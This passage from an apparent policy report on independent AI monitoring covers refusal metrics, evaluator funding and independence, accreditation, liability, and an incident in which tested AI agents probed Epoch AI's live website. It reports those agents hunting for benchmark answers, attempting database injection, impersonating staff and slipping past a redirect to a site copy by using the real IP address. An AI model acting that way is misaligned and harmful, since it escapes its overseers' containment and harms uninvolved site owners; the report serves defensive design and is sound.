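FPR is the false-alarm rate in the first row, $b$ is the share of the group who reoffend, $v$ is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and $m$ is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk. If $b$ differs between two groups, a tool with the same $v$ and $m$ for both must have different false-alarm rates, unless it is perfect or never correctly flags a reoffender. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters, because it can't be determined from the data.

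Refusals cause the same problem in chatbot tests. Suppose volunteers ask two chatbots 1,000 questions each. The first answers them all and gives 20 dangerous answers. The second refuses half and gives 15 dangerous answers among the other 500. The second has a lower rate of dangerous answers per question (1.5% against 2%) but a higher rate per answer (3% against 2%). If the network chooses its main measure after seeing the results, either company can push for the one that favours it. The network should publish its main measure before it collects any answers, and could enter it in an append-only log to prove the date.

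### Who pays the monitors

A network has to pay for software, answers, graders and legal advice. RIPE Atlas has the steadiest income of the three internet networks because RIPE NCC's members pay regular fees. OONI's grants are less secure. In March 2025 the US government cut off the Open Technology Fund, one of OONI's main supporters, and reversed the decision after the fund sued.

AI monitors have the added problem that much of the available money comes from AI companies or their investors. Many assessors are small and risk depending on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

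More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. The letter says that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should have full editorial control and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. It also says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, or have other significant business with them.

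These rules deal with direct payment better than with careers and future access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, for overlooking recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who is offered a lucrative job by the company he is evaluating and fears that a critical report would lose him both the job and future evaluations. Disclosure rules could cover the job offer fairly easily, but they would not remove the fear of losing access. Monitors who use ordinary accounts face less of this pressure, though they also see much less.

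Preventing companies from choosing their auditors could weaken the link between payment and findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would have little reason to please a particular client. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could stay out, and an unhappy member might threaten to leave.

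AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI companies to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge a danger. Insurers would then have a strong reason to look for harms that lead to claims, but much less reason to measure a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, which may never lead to a lawsuit.

#### Accreditation

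Accreditation could help people tell competent monitors from incompetent ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. It offers a standard set of interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template, which the researchers tried on two systems and discussed with six experts. Such a small trial can't show whether two teams using the materials would reach the same verdict, which is what an accreditation body would most need to know.

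The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators for their competence, independence and integrity, partly so that companies feel safe sharing confidential information with them. Confidentiality is a good reason to accredit evaluators who work inside companies. But requiring accreditation for everyone would exclude patients' groups and volunteers, who don't need confidential information to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen. A network could instead accredit its coordinators and graders and let anyone collect answers.

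Accreditation also doesn't guarantee that auditors ask useful questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In her earlier survey for the same organisation, Bogen valued specific tests because they can trigger action, but warned against letting them replace a broader search for harm. She also argued for funding to pay participants properly, which would help a network recruit people who can't afford to volunteer.

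Even an honest, well-funded assessor may measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. So a network's financial rules can't replace outside review of its questions and grading.

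#### Liability

A network also has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If it wrongly reports that a pharmacy's chatbot endangers patients, the pharmacy may lose customers and sue. Volunteers may face claims that they broke the terms of service. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., February 2025) found no major developer that fully protected outside evaluators, and the safe harbours that researchers have proposed still depend mostly on companies' goodwill. It would be unfair to leave volunteers with this risk, so a registered organisation could take responsibility for the test plan and published findings, buy insurance, and tell volunteers before they join which risks it can't cover.

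### When a test reaches someone else's website

Tests of AI agents can also harm uninvolved people. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October 2026, when agents that the evaluation company Trajectory Labs was testing probed Epoch's live website and impersonated its staff. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the agents accessed no private data.

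Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had set the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They searched Epoch's site for benchmark answers that did not exist and tried to inject database commands into it. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to it twice. In its own account, Trajectory acknowledged that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

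Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, obtain informed consent before testing, actively monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each organisation behaved well partly because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but two reports from organisations with reputations to protect are weak evidence that publicity is enough to ensure good behaviour. A bystander with no security staff might never have noticed the agents.

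The standards would need to be adapted somewhat for a volunteer network. If monitors had to get the pharmacy's consent before every test, the pharmacy could give them a better chatbot during the test. It is more important to get consent from the owners of other systems that an agent might attack. Asking a chatbot about ibuprofen puts no such system at risk, but an agent that can browse the web and run commands may reach thousands of them.

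A network that tests agents should block every outside connection except those on an approved list, because redirecting a website's name did not stop Trajectory's agents from using its numerical address. Someone also has to be on duty with the power to stop every volunteer's test at once. Otherwise, agents running on 400 volunteers' computers could all cause the same incident before anyone read the first log.
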